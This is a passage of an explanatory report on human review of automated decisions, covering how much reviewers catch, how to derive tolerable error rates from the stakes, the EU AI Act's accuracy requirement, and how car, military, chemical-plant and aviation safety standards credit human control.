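The proof assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort. Doctors also care about patients and keeping their licences, so the cost of keeping doctors attentive probably rises less steeply. The model better fits people who review thousands of items for piecework pay, as many data labellers do. Reviewers may also misjudge how good the AI is, and *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how this affects their effort and the combined result.

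### Green's objection to oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) criticises the law because of similar doubts. According to a summary in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found that they call for limits on fully automated decisions and emphasise human discretion. Yet there is little evidence that people can reliably provide the supervision these policies require.

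If human reviewers can't catch a system's errors, requiring oversight may do harm. An agency can make a faulty system seem legitimate by pointing to the official who signs off on each output. Without that official, the agency would have to defend the system's accuracy. Green therefore proposes that institutions show that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do so. Others add that the official may end up taking the blame for the system's errors.

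Letting reviewed systems make more errors is a serious problem if the reviewers don't catch those errors. Suppose a rule allows an error rate of 2% without human review and 5% with it, and two agencies buy the same program, which errs 5% of the time. The agency without a reviewer can't use the program. The other agency can use it by hiring someone who approves every decision, although this review makes the public no safer.

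Critics point out that organisations often buy these systems because people make too many mistakes, and then ask the same people to catch the system's mistakes. Reviewers may still help, since people and machines can fail on different cases, but organisations shouldn't assume that a reviewer is more accurate than the system.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence on oversight is mixed, and they ask what makes it work when it does. They argue that a person can reliably reduce a system's risks only under four conditions:

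- The person has the power to change what happens. A stop button that doesn't work is no use, and neither is a right to object if the organisation ignores objections.
- They know enough about the system and the case to recognise a risk and choose a response.
- They can control their own attention and actions. Supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
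- They want to reduce the risk.

Ghanem proposes ways to check whether an organisation provides such conditions. Reviewers should be able to do the task without the machine and practise doing so regularly. The organisation can compare the time reviewers spend on a case with the time a competent person needs, check decision records for missing evidence, and run drills to see how quickly someone can halt the system. It can also check whether reviewers ever overrule a machine that is known to make errors, because those who never do aren't really reviewing its decisions.

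The heart-sound participants met some of these conditions. They had the final say and could replay each recording as often as they liked, but they lacked accurate information about how well the system was currently working. Ghanem also recommends that reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's, citing earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. Recording a judgement first isn't enough, though, when people have been misled about the machine's accuracy.

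This only partly answers Green. The conditions cover what an organisation should give its reviewers, but reviewers with time, training and authority may still miss most of the errors. Finding out requires counting how many errors they catch and how many they miss.

### Measuring a catch rate with planted errors

An organisation can slip cases with known errors into a reviewer's normal work and count how many the reviewer corrects. It should also include cases it knows the machine got right, to measure the wrongful override rate. Someone has to remove any planted errors the reviewer misses before they affect anybody.

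Yin and colleagues describe two ways to make these cases. One is to alter correct outputs, which is easy on a large scale, but the artificial errors have to look like mistakes the machine would really make. The other is to reuse mistakes that people have already corrected. These are realistic, but a new system won't have many of them.

Planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are. A reviewer may easily spot a wrong date that a manager has inserted but miss the machine's own errors, especially if the reviewer follows the same faulty rule as the machine, as Michigan's staff did. Ghanem tests for this by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the machine's own errors by their miss rate on errors from an independent source. If a reviewer misses 30% of the machine's errors and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and the planted errors have led to a large underestimate of how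 many machine errors the reviewer misses. He recommends calculating the ratio separately for each type of error and repeating the test whenever the model changes.

Planting errors also changes the behaviour being measured, because people are more attentive when they meet errors more often. A catch rate measured this way may therefore hold only while the planting continues, which is a good reason to continue it. Yin and colleagues also use planted errors to solve the payment problem. In the earlier example, an employer could plant errors in 5% of cases and pay slightly more than $20 for each one the reviewer corrects. Checking would then be worth the dollar of effort, and the bonuses would cost about a dollar per case no matter how accurate the machine became.

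The precision of a measured catch rate also depends on the number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches 16 out of 20, the measured rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. If the reviewer catches 80 out of 100, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%.

This uncertainty greatly affects how accurate a reviewed system must be. Suppose an organisation can accept errors in 2% of final decisions, and its reviewers wrongly change 0.5% of the machine's correct outputs. By the harm formula, the machine can err 7.7% of the time if reviewers catch 80% of its errors, but only 3.6% of the time if they catch 58%. If they catch 20%, as the inexperienced radiologists did, it can err only 1.9% of the time, so it must be slightly more accurate than a machine that works alone.

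A cautious organisation would therefore use the low end of the interval, and would not count on review to reduce errors until it had tested its reviewers. It can run that test on old cases before the system goes live. The test should also measure the wrongful override rate. If reviewers turned 10% of correct outputs into harmful errors, even a machine that never made a mistake would exceed the 2% limit after review.

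## How to derive a required accuracy from the stakes

An organisation that knows its reviewers' catch rate can work out how accurate its machine must be only after someone decides how many errors are tolerable. The 2% limit in the last example was arbitrary. A real limit depends on how much harm the errors do, and philosophers of science debated that kind of judgement long before anyone automated benefit decisions.

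### Inductive risk

Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be, so scientists can't do their work without making value judgements. He pointed out that we would want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective, because a mistake about the drug could kill people.

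Philosophers use Carl Hempel's term *inductive risk* for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists face this risk well before they reach a conclusion. One of her examples was research on whether dioxins, a family of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting the doubtful slides as cancerous could lead to needless regulation, while counting them as harmless could leave people exposed to dioxins. People who label training images for a melanoma detector make a similar choice with every doubtful mole.

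Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. They should report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it. A single finding can inform decisions with different stakes, so no one standard of evidence would suit them all. For example, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain doesn't need to know whether her listeners are planning a picnic or pouring concrete. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability still accepts a hypothesis, namely that this probability is the right one.

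Jeffrey's division of labour works for a melanoma detector that reports a 12% chance of cancer to a dermatologist, but not for one that sends results directly to patients, because that detector has to turn the 12% into either an all-clear or a referral. Choosing the cut-off implies a view of how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless appointment. A developer who leaves it at 50% has treated the two as equally bad, perhaps without noticing. The developer can pass the choice on to the hospital, but somebody has to make it before the system starts acting.

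### From the cost of errors to a cut-off

Suppose a system estimates the probability, *p*, that a claimant committed fraud. Let C_FP be the harm of a false charge (a false positive) and C_FN the harm of a missed fraud (a false negative). If the system charges the claimant, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it leaves the claimant alone, the expected harm is *p* × C_FN. Charging does no more harm than leaving the claimant alone when:

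*p* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false charge is nine times as bad as a missed fraud, the cut-off for charging someone is a 90% chance of fraud, or 9/(9 + 1). A lower cut-off would allow charges that do more harm than they prevent. For example, if ten people each have an 80% chance of having committed fraud, charging them all would falsely accuse about two. That does 18 units of harm, counting each missed fraud as one unit. Charging none of them would miss about eight frauds, which does 8 units of harm.

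We can also use the formula to work out how any cut-off weighs the two harms. A cut-off of 75% implies that a false charge is three times as bad as a missed fraud. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which gives a cut-off of about 91%. Michigan later reversed 85% of the unappealed fraud findings that its software had made alone. If we count each reversal as a false charge, the findings did less harm than accusing no one only if a missed fraud was nearly six times as bad as a false charge. That ratio seems hard to defend, given that the penalty was four times the debt.

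A reviewer lowers the cut-off by reducing the expected harm of proposing a false charge. If the reviewer stops 60% of false charges and no true ones, that harm falls from 9 to 3.6 (40% of 9), and the cut-off falls to 3.6/4.6, or about 78%. The table shows how the cut-off changes with the reviewer.

| Reviewer | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Stops 10% of false charges and no true ones | 89% |
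| Stops 60% of false charges and no true ones | 78% |
| Stops 60% of false charges and 10% of true ones | 80% |

The system may propose charging someone whose probability of fraud is 85% if the best reviewer in the table checks the proposal. Without a reviewer, it must leave that person alone or refer the case to someone else. A reviewer who stops only 10% of false charges hardly lowers the cut-off.

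These calculations assume that the reviewer is equally good at catching errors at every probability, and that a charge the reviewer stops does no harm. They also assume the probabilities are right. If only 70% of the people to whom the system gives a 90% probability have committed fraud, charging ten of them would do 27 units of harm, while leaving them alone would do 7.

The factor of nine is harder to defend than the arithmetic. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a similar method, in which a developer multiplies the penalty for one kind of error by a factor for its relative importance. They point out that using any such factor assumes we can weigh, for example, a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, which some ethicists dispute. Every cut-off implies a factor, so refusing to choose one doesn't avoid the problem. But these ethicists could reply that an implied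 factor only describes what the system does and can't justify it.

### From tolerable errors to an acceptance threshold

A cut-off doesn't limit how many errors the system makes in total. To set that limit, someone has to choose *B*, the number of uncorrected errors that would be tolerable among *N* decisions. If the machine's error rate is *e* and the catch rate is *d*, then *N* × *e* × (1 − *d*) errors take effect. Keeping that number to *B* or below requires:

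*e* ≤ *B* / (*N* × (1 − *d*))

Without a reviewer, *d* is zero and the limit is simply *B*/*N*.

A company that uses a system to sort a million scanned letters into departments' inboxes might tolerate 10,000 errors, because a clerk who receives a misdirected letter can forward it in a few seconds. An agency whose system terminates a million people's benefits might tolerate only 100 errors, because a wrongful termination can leave a family unable to pay the rent. With these invented numbers, the first system must be 99% accurate and the second 99.99%.

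| | Sorting letters | Terminating benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable errors per million | 10,000 | 100 |
| Highest error rate with no reviewer | 1% | 0.01% |
| Highest error rate if a reviewer catches 10% | 1.1% | 0.011% |
| Highest error rate if a reviewer catches 60% | 2.5% | 0.025% |

In this example, the stakes change the required error rate by a factor of 100, while a good reviewer changes it by a factor of only 2.5. Even with that reviewer, the system that terminates benefits is allowed only one-fortieth the error rate of the unreviewed letter sorter. If the stakes differ this much, a reviewer can't make up for using a system built for low-stakes work.

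The formula leaves out correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overrides. If *w* is the share of correct decisions overridden this way, the highest allowable error rate becomes (*B*/*N* − *w*) / (1 − *d* − *w*). When the reviewer who catches 60% of the letter sorter's errors also misdirects 0.5% of the correctly sorted letters, the sorter's limit falls from 2.5% to about 1.3%. In the benefits example, a wrongful override lets someone keep money they aren't entitled to. This doesn't count towards the limit of 100, which covers only wrongful terminations. If the agency did count it, then even with a machine that made no errors, a reviewer who wrongly stopped 0.5% of a million terminations would make 5,000 mistakes, 50 times the limit.

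A fixed limit on the number of errors can also give absurd results when *N* is small. An office that terminated only 200 people's benefits could be wrong half the time and still stay within a limit of 100. A sensible rule would therefore also cap *B*/*N*, the average risk each person faces. A fixed error rate has the opposite problem when a system grows. If the agency's caseload rises tenfold, each person faces the same risk as before, but 1,000 families wrongly lose their benefits instead of 100.

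A system can use the right cut-off and still fail the acceptance threshold. Suppose the agency also thinks a wrongful termination is nine times as bad as a missed one, so its system ends benefits whenever the probability that termination is correct is at least 90%. If that probability averages 97% across the million terminations, about 30,000 of them will be wrong. The agency could raise the cut-off, but then it would miss more people who should lose their benefits. An agency that insists on a limit of 100 wrongful terminations must think either that each one is far more than nine times as bad as a missed one, or that people have a claim not to be wrongly terminated, whatever the total harms on each side.

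### How many test cases it takes

Proving that a system has a very low error rate is harder than setting the requirement. If an organisation tests a system with error rate *e* on *n* independent cases with known answers, the probability that it gets them all right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. For 95% confidence that the true error rate is below *e*, that probability must be at most 5%, which takes roughly 3/*e* cases, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

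The letter sorter would need about 300 test cases without an error to support a limit of 1%. The system that terminates benefits would need about 30,000 to support a limit of 0.01%. If it passed only 300, the agency could be confident only that it would make fewer than about 10,000 wrongful terminations in a million cases, which is a hundred times the limit. A single error in the test raises the required numbers to about 470 and 47,000.

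Good systems often fail such tests. A letter sorter with an error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting 300 cases in a row right. With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A developer who wants to pass reliably therefore needs either a much larger test that allows some errors or a system with an error rate far below the limit.

Choosing 95% confidence is also a value judgement, as Rudner's argument implies. At that level, a system whose error rate is just above the limit has a 5% chance of passing. An agency might accept that risk for sorting letters but want 99% confidence before it lets a system terminate benefits. Reaching 99% would take about 46,000 test cases.

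A reviewer also reduces the testing needed. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, confirming the error limits of 2.5% and 0.025% takes about 120 and 12,000 test cases. But the organisation also has to prove the catch rate, which requires planting errors for reviewers to find.

Someone also has to establish the right answer for each test case. If a caseworker needs half an hour to establish whether a termination is correct, 300 cases take one caseworker about a month and 30,000 take about nine years. The caseworkers must be extremely accurate. If they are wrong 1% of the time, about 300 of the 30,000 answers will be wrong, and the agency will have to recheck every case where the caseworkers and the system disagree to tell a system that makes three errors from one that makes thirty.

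The cases also have to be independent and resemble those the system will handle in use. Several photographs of the same patient's moles are not independent tests, which is why Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest it may be better to divide the data by patient than by image. In Michigan, the software made its averaging error on people with irregular wages, so a test on 30,000 people with steady wages would not have revealed it. Changing the model can introduce new errors, so the agency can't assume an old test result still holds.

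*Bootstrapping*, a common way to estimate uncertainty, can be badly misleading when a system makes no errors on its test. In this method, a developer draws many new test sets at random from the original one and measures how much the score varies. With no errors in the original set, there will be none in the new sets either. The score won't vary at all, so a perfect result on ten cases will look as certain as one on 30,000.

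### Four choices behind an accuracy figure

The calculations so far assume that everyone agrees on what counts as an error and how to count it. In practice, the answers depend on four choices that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify: metrics, balance, measurement and threshold.

The limit on wrongful terminations applies to precision, the share of terminations that are correct. A system could meet it by terminating benefits in only the few clearest cases, while missing almost everyone else who was no longer eligible. The agency therefore also needs a requirement for recall, the share of ineligible people the system finds.

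Developers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which weights them equally and can hide a large difference in harm. The table compares two systems that look for 1,000 frauds, again assuming that a false charge is nine times as bad as a missed fraud.

| | Cautious system | Aggressive system |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90% | 60% |
| Recall | 60% | 90% |
| F1 score | 72% | 72% |
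| False charges | 67 | 600 |
| Missed frauds | 400 | 100 |
| Total harm | about 1,000 | 5,500 |

The scores are identical, but the aggressive system does more than five times as much harm. A variant of the F1 score lets developers give more weight to precision or recall, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that the weight has a non-linear effect, so it's hard to choose correctly or to work out afterwards what values it reflected. Reporting precision and recall separately is more transparent, but someone then has to set a threshold for each, which again requires deciding which matters more.

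Measuring these metrics involves value judgements because a test set can't represent every group equally well. Developers usually try to match the full data's proportions for characteristics such as sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis. Matching every combination takes a very large dataset, so they often match each characteristic separately and may end up with few cases from, say, Black women. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the 30,000 test cases. If the system gets all 600 of its cases right, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the error rate for that group, fifty times the agency's limit.

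A system can perform well for every group and still be unreliable for a particular person. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) examine how models with similar overall accuracy can decide the same person's case differently. Two models that each get 99% of a million yes-or-no decisions right could disagree about as many as 20,000 people. Arbitrary details, such as how a developer prepared the data, may determine which of those people the system gets wrong. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that developers train several comparably accurate models, measure how much they disagree about each person, and give that information to the organisations that use the system. Models that agree can still be wrong, since they can all learn the same mistake from the same data.

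The threshold is often set by comparison with people, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask which people. A system could outperform the average dermatologist and still be worse than the best one, or have better recall than both but worse precision. They think a system that only decides whom a doctor should see first might be acceptable even if it performs worse than the existing procedure. But a system might need to outperform people if its decisions are harder to contest or it may be biased. The developer must also decide how much of the uncertainty range has to lie above the threshold. A system that scores 96% on a small test, with a range of 91% to 99%, passes a 95% threshold only if the developer ignores the part of the range below 95%.

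### Why the EU AI Act gives no number

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. In its request for technical standards, the European Commission defined accuracy as the system's ability to do the task it was designed for, which is broader than the share of correct outputs. Frohnapfel and colleagues explain that the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and on the generally acknowledged state of the art.

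The Act contains no figure partly because EU product law usually sets general requirements and leaves the technical details to standards. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law, although it may show compliance in another way. This approach has worked for lifts and machinery. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that no single number could work for AI, because the Act covers too many different uses and the right level depends on value judgements about each one. The same threshold would be too strict for one use and too lenient for another, as the examples of the letters and the benefits show.

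Companies must choose their metrics, justify them and document the results, including results for the specific people or groups on whom the system is meant to be used. Most are allowed to assess their own compliance. Spain's AI supervisory agency advises them to base their metrics on the system's purpose and the risks they have identified, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*. This comes close to deriving the required accuracy from the stakes, but each company still decides how much risk is tolerable.

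The Act doesn't exempt reviewed systems from these duties. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act* describes them, involving a human doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for. A company could still argue that lower accuracy is "appropriate" when people review the outputs, but it should then have to show how many errors those people catch.

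The standard that was meant to help has been reorganized. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected the draft prEN 18229-2 to cover both accuracy and robustness (how well a system copes with errors and unexpected conditions). By July 2026, that number belonged to a draft on transparency, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards body, listed no part on accuracy in the same series. Accuracy now has its own draft, prEN 18229-4. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the starting date for both that project and a separate part on robustness.

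The new standard is unlikely to supply the missing numbers. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as a set of concepts, requirements and guidance that isn't specific to any sector, and a document that covers every sector can hardly state how many wrongful benefit terminations are tolerable. Portail Qualité lists more specialised standards in progress for image recognition and language processing, but these concern how to evaluate such systems. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported that in October 2026 the Commission announced official recognition of a European standard for high-risk AI, but that standard covers quality management, and a company can have excellent procedures for checking accuracy and still set its threshold too low.

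### Who decides how many errors are tolerable

Under the AI Act, the company that develops a system first decides how accurate it has to be, and regulators may challenge that decision later. This gives the company a conflict of interest, because it pays for extra accuracy while other people suffer from the errors. It also lacks two of the inputs to the formula for the highest tolerable error rate, the number of decisions and the catch rate, because both depend on the organisation that uses the system. A developer could state its assumed catch rate in the instructions, so that an agency with weaker reviewers would know it needed a more accurate system.

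Developers may not know enough about their own products either. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with staff at a bank on how to build recruitment software that complies with the Act (*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). In their example, the software uses another company's general-purpose language model to read CVs and score applicants. The recruitment company is legally responsible for the finished system, but it may struggle to get the technical information needed to show that the system complies.

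Standards committees could set limits for whole industries, but they aren't elected, and they usually avoid hard ethical questions. They are under pressure to work quickly. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European organisations responsible for the AI standards, decided that a standard could skip its formal vote if the earlier consultation went well. Comments from that consultation would have to wait for the next version. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and note that the consultation remains open to all national members and stakeholders.

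In November 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). In a letter to the Commission's president (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*), she acknowledged that the Commission had engaged constructively with her inquiry and had clarified several aspects of its role.

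A legislature has a better claim to decide how many families a public agency may wrongly deprive of benefits, though it can't set such a limit for every product. The people at risk know most about the harm, but they might reasonably say that no errors are tolerable. A limit of zero would rule out both automation and human caseworkers, since no test can prove that either never errs.

Surveys could show what level of accuracy the public would accept, but existing ones don't ask for a number. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) analysed answers from 170 people in an online survey from September 2024. When asked how important it was for AI tools to give accurate outputs, 24.1% chose "extremely important" for work and 8.8% did for personal life. Including those who chose "very important", the figures were 67% and 33%.

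This is weak evidence that people want more accuracy when mistakes have worse consequences, because "work" includes drafting a routine email and "personal life" can include asking about chest pain. The survey also didn't define accuracy or ask whether respondents checked the outputs. People who relied heavily on AI at work were less likely to want more accuracy there than at home. Besanson and Todeschini suggest that these people may have become comfortable with occasional errors.

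To get the public's help in choosing *B*, an agency would need to ask how many families in a million it could wrongly cut off before it should stop using the system. It would also need to tell people how many families its caseworkers wrongly cut off now.

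## How safety standards weigh human control against required reliability

Several safety standards for cars, weapons and chemical plants set a machine's required reliability according to how bad a failure would be and whether anyone could still prevent the harm after the machine failed.

### Drivers and the required integrity of a car

ISO 26262 is the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. A carmaker that follows it lists hazards, such as the car braking for no reason, and rates each one for severity, exposure and controllability. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) summarises these ratings. Severity runs from 1 (light or moderate injuries) to 3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive). Exposure, the standard's term for likelihood, runs from 1 (very low) to 4 (high). Controllability runs from C1 (simple to control)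 to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

Together the three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. The carmaker can find the level by adding the ratings, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Hazards with a lower total need no ASIL, and neither do hazards that drivers can generally control, which have a controllability rating of zero.

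The table keeps severity and exposure at their worst and changes only what the driver can do. The failure rates are Lohn's approximations.

| Controllability | Required level | Approximate tolerable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| C0, controllable in general | none | – |
| C1, simple to control | B | 1 in 10 million hours |
| C2, normally controllable | C | 1 in 10 million hours |
| C3, difficult or impossible to control | D | 1 in 100 million hours |

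Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* defines C2 as harm that at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid. If exactly 90% of drivers would avoid a crash, removing the driver multiplies crashes by ten, and the tolerable failure rate also falls by a factor of ten from C2 to C3. The catch-rate formula also gives a factor of ten for a reviewer who catches 90% of errors. The match is partly luck, since the tolerable rate doesn't change between C1 and C2. Electronic Design also warns that choosing an ASIL involves many assumptions.

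Because the carmaker adds the ratings, good control can make up for high severity. A frequent hazard that causes only light injuries but that no driver can prevent gets a B. So does an equally frequent hazard that could kill someone but that drivers can easily prevent. This method relies heavily on drivers, which is justified only if they actually step in. In Lohn's examples, an airbag that goes off by accident requires a D, while the failure of both rear lights requires only an A.

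A driverless car gets no credit for a driver's ability to correct failures, because the person inside may be blind or may never have learned to drive. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* predicts that controllability ratings will rise to C3 for most hazards once a car reaches automation level 3, at which it drives itself under some conditions. The same braking system that needed only a B rating when drivers could easily correct its failures would then need a D.

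Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the controllability rating can't apply directly to a car with no driver, because its definition assumes an attentive one. They would instead rate *transferability*, the car's ability to hand control to a fallback system and reach a safe state, for example by pulling onto the shoulder, before a failure of its main driving system can cause harm. They grade it from T0 (a seamless handover) to T3 (no workable fallback).

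The grade depends on the low end of the confidence interval for the fallback's success rate, and the carmaker must report it separately for each kind of fault and each set of driving conditions. A fallback claimed to be T1 may deserve only a T3 on a road with a blocked shoulder. Shinde and colleagues would treat a gap of two grades as proof that the claim doesn't hold on that road. They would also measure how well the car's actions can be predicted by pedestrians and other drivers, who may still be able to avoid a crash.

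Three of the six authors work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, and such a company has an interest in getting credit for its fallbacks. But the proposal is stricter about a machine fallback than ISO 26262 is about a human driver. A carmaker would have to test the fallback, while ISO 26262 lets it rate a hazard as controllable partly by assumption.

### Control categories for military software

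The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually known as MIL-STD-882E, deals with software more explicitly. Developers place each software function in one of five *control categories*, according to how much the software controls and what could stop it. A matrix combines the category with the severity of the possible accident to give an index from 1 to 5. A lower index means more work to check the software.

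| Severity | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Redundant fault tolerant | Influential | No safety impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Critical | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Marginal | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Negligible | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Suppose software turns a heavy gun turret, and its developers rate the injuries it could cause as critical. If nothing could stop a wrong movement in time, the software is autonomous and its index is 1. The developers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. If independent safety mechanisms have time to stop the turret, the index is 2 and the developers can leave out the code analysis. If someone has to complete each command, and redundant mechanisms guard against each hazard, the index is 3 and they can also leave out the design analysis. If the software only gives the operator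 safety information, and the operator doesn't need to act on it to avoid an accident, the index is 4 and the developers only have to run safety tests.

Human control makes little difference at either end of the severity scale. When an accident could be catastrophic, autonomous and semi-autonomous software both get an index of 1, so a person's ability to intervene doesn't reduce the required work. When the harm would be negligible, even autonomous software needs only safety tests.

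In the turret example, having a person approve each command isn't enough to reach an index of 3, because the definition also requires redundant, independent protection against each hazard. An agency would therefore get little credit for the official in Green's objection, who approves everything. The standard calls whoever or whatever intervenes a "control entity", so intervention by another machine can also earn credit.

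Software that only displays information can also count as semi-autonomous if an operator must act on it immediately to prevent an accident. An alarm that fails to sound can be as dangerous as a wrong command, because it leads the operator to omit a necessary action.

Elsewhere in the standard, the Department of Defense ranks ways of reducing risk from most to least effective. The best is to design the hazard out, followed by changes that make an accident rarer or milder, devices that interrupt it, and warnings. Procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and developers should avoid relying on them alone when an accident could be critical or catastrophic. Asking a person to watch a system carefully is a procedure, so it falls in this last group.

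The 2012 text doesn't mention machine learning. The department amended the standard in September 2023. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for people who work in defence procurement, lists AI and autonomy among the hazards that developers must assess.

### What an operator is worth in a chemical plant

Engineers who design chemical plants often use *layer-of-protection analysis*, in which they list the independent safeguards between a fault and an accident and estimate how often each would fail. They commonly count a trained operator's response to an alarm as one of these safeguards and assume that it fails one time in ten, which reduces the estimated risk by a factor of ten.

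For example, suppose a reactor overheats once every ten years and would explode each time without safeguards. The company will accept one explosion in 10,000 years, so its safeguards together can fail at most once in 1,000 overheatings. If the operator fails one time in ten, an automatic shutdown system can fail at most one time in 100. Without the operator, the shutdown system must fail no more than one time in 1,000.

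IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four Safety Integrity Levels for equipment that rarely has to act. Lohn gives their failure rates as roughly one in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 uses. Removing the operator therefore raises the level the shutdown system must meet from 2 to 3. By the rule of three, it also raises the number of successful trials needed to prove the system's reliability from about 300 to about 3,000.

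A factor of ten corresponds to a catch rate of 90%. In the medical experiments, only the intensive-care physicians came close to that rate. If the plant's operator caught only 58% of the overheatings, the rate in the heart-sound experiment, the company could expect an explosion about every 2,400 years instead of every 10,000. To stay within its limit, it would need a shutdown system that failed at most once in about 420 uses.

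An operator may well do better than the heart-sound participants, because the operator has an alarm and a written procedure, while the participants had to notice the failure by themselves. A reviewer reading plausible AI outputs is closer to the participants' situation, so an organisation shouldn't assume that the reviewer reduces risk by a factor of ten without measuring the reduction.

The operator also has to be independent of whatever failed. If the operator's alarm and the automatic shutdown rely on the same broken thermometer, neither will respond, so the plant has only one safeguard even though its safety analysis lists two. Michigan's investigators had the same weakness because they averaged wages just as the software did.

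### Aviation's AI levels

Aviation standards allow the least important software about one failure in 1,000 hours and the most critical about one in a billion hours, according to Lohn. Regulators have also begun to classify AI by how much people control it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance has three levels: AI that assists people, AI that works with them as a team, and advanced automation. It subdivides advanced automation by whether a person can still override the system. The detailed guidance covers only assistance and teamwork, so a developer can't learn from it how to show that an AI system nobody can override is safe enough.

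### Autonomy and impact in proposals for AI

Researchers have proposed similar schemes for AI outside engineering. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, suggest that hospitals running drug trials should supervise an AI tool according to both its autonomy and its effect on the trial. Autonomy ranges from administrative support, through decision support and partly automated work, to fully autonomous action. A tool that summarises internal paperwork may be as autonomous as one that explains a trial to patients, but the second tool needs more testing and closer supervision because its explanation could persuade someone to join a trial they have misunderstood.

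Wójcik and colleagues also show why a single accuracy figure would be a poor guide. If a tool overlooks an eligible patient, the trial loses a participant and probably nobody notices, but if it lets an ineligible patient enrol, the hospital has committed a major breach of the trial's rules. They advise against letting AI decide eligibility alone, and want a person to make and record a decision before the tool's suggestion enters the screening log. They also recommend that a hospital first run the tool alongside its existing process, and set the acceptance threshold before testing starts so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results. They describe their framework as unvalidated, and it contains no error rates that would let a hospital calculate how much better an unsupervised tool must be.

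*Standardizing Intelligence* (Imperial, Jones and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) examines AI that helps people comply with technical standards. It sorts 34 standards into four levels of criticality, based on how serious the harm from non-compliance would be and how many people it could affect.

| Criticality | Example | What an error could do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Conventions for writing Python code | Ordinary software can easily detect it |
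| Moderate | International accounting standards | Experts can manage and correct it |
| High | Privacy law, clinical trial protocols | Significant consequences |
| Extreme | Nuclear safety standards | Possibly catastrophic and irreversible |

In Imperial and colleagues' scheme, the tolerable error falls to zero as criticality rises, and supervision by human experts goes from occasional to required. In the car and military schemes, more human control can make up for less reliability, but Imperial and colleagues want more of both as the stakes rise. A developer therefore can't use their scheme to work out how accurate an unreviewed system must be, and at the two highest levels no system should go unreviewed.

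A system that never erred would leave an expert nothing to correct, so zero errors makes more sense as a goal for the final document, after the expert has checked it. Imperial and colleagues mostly assigned the levels themselves, but spoke to two practitioners about the healthcare and engineering standards.

A matrix of human control against stakes only works if the two are separate. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, define high-stakes systems partly by how unlikely oversight is to reverse an error. By that definition, removing the human reviewer raises both the stakes and the autonomy, so the matrix counts one change twice. ISO 26262 avoids this by having carmakers rate the severity of an injury separately from the driver's ability to prevent it.

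### An AI safety case with no criticality rating

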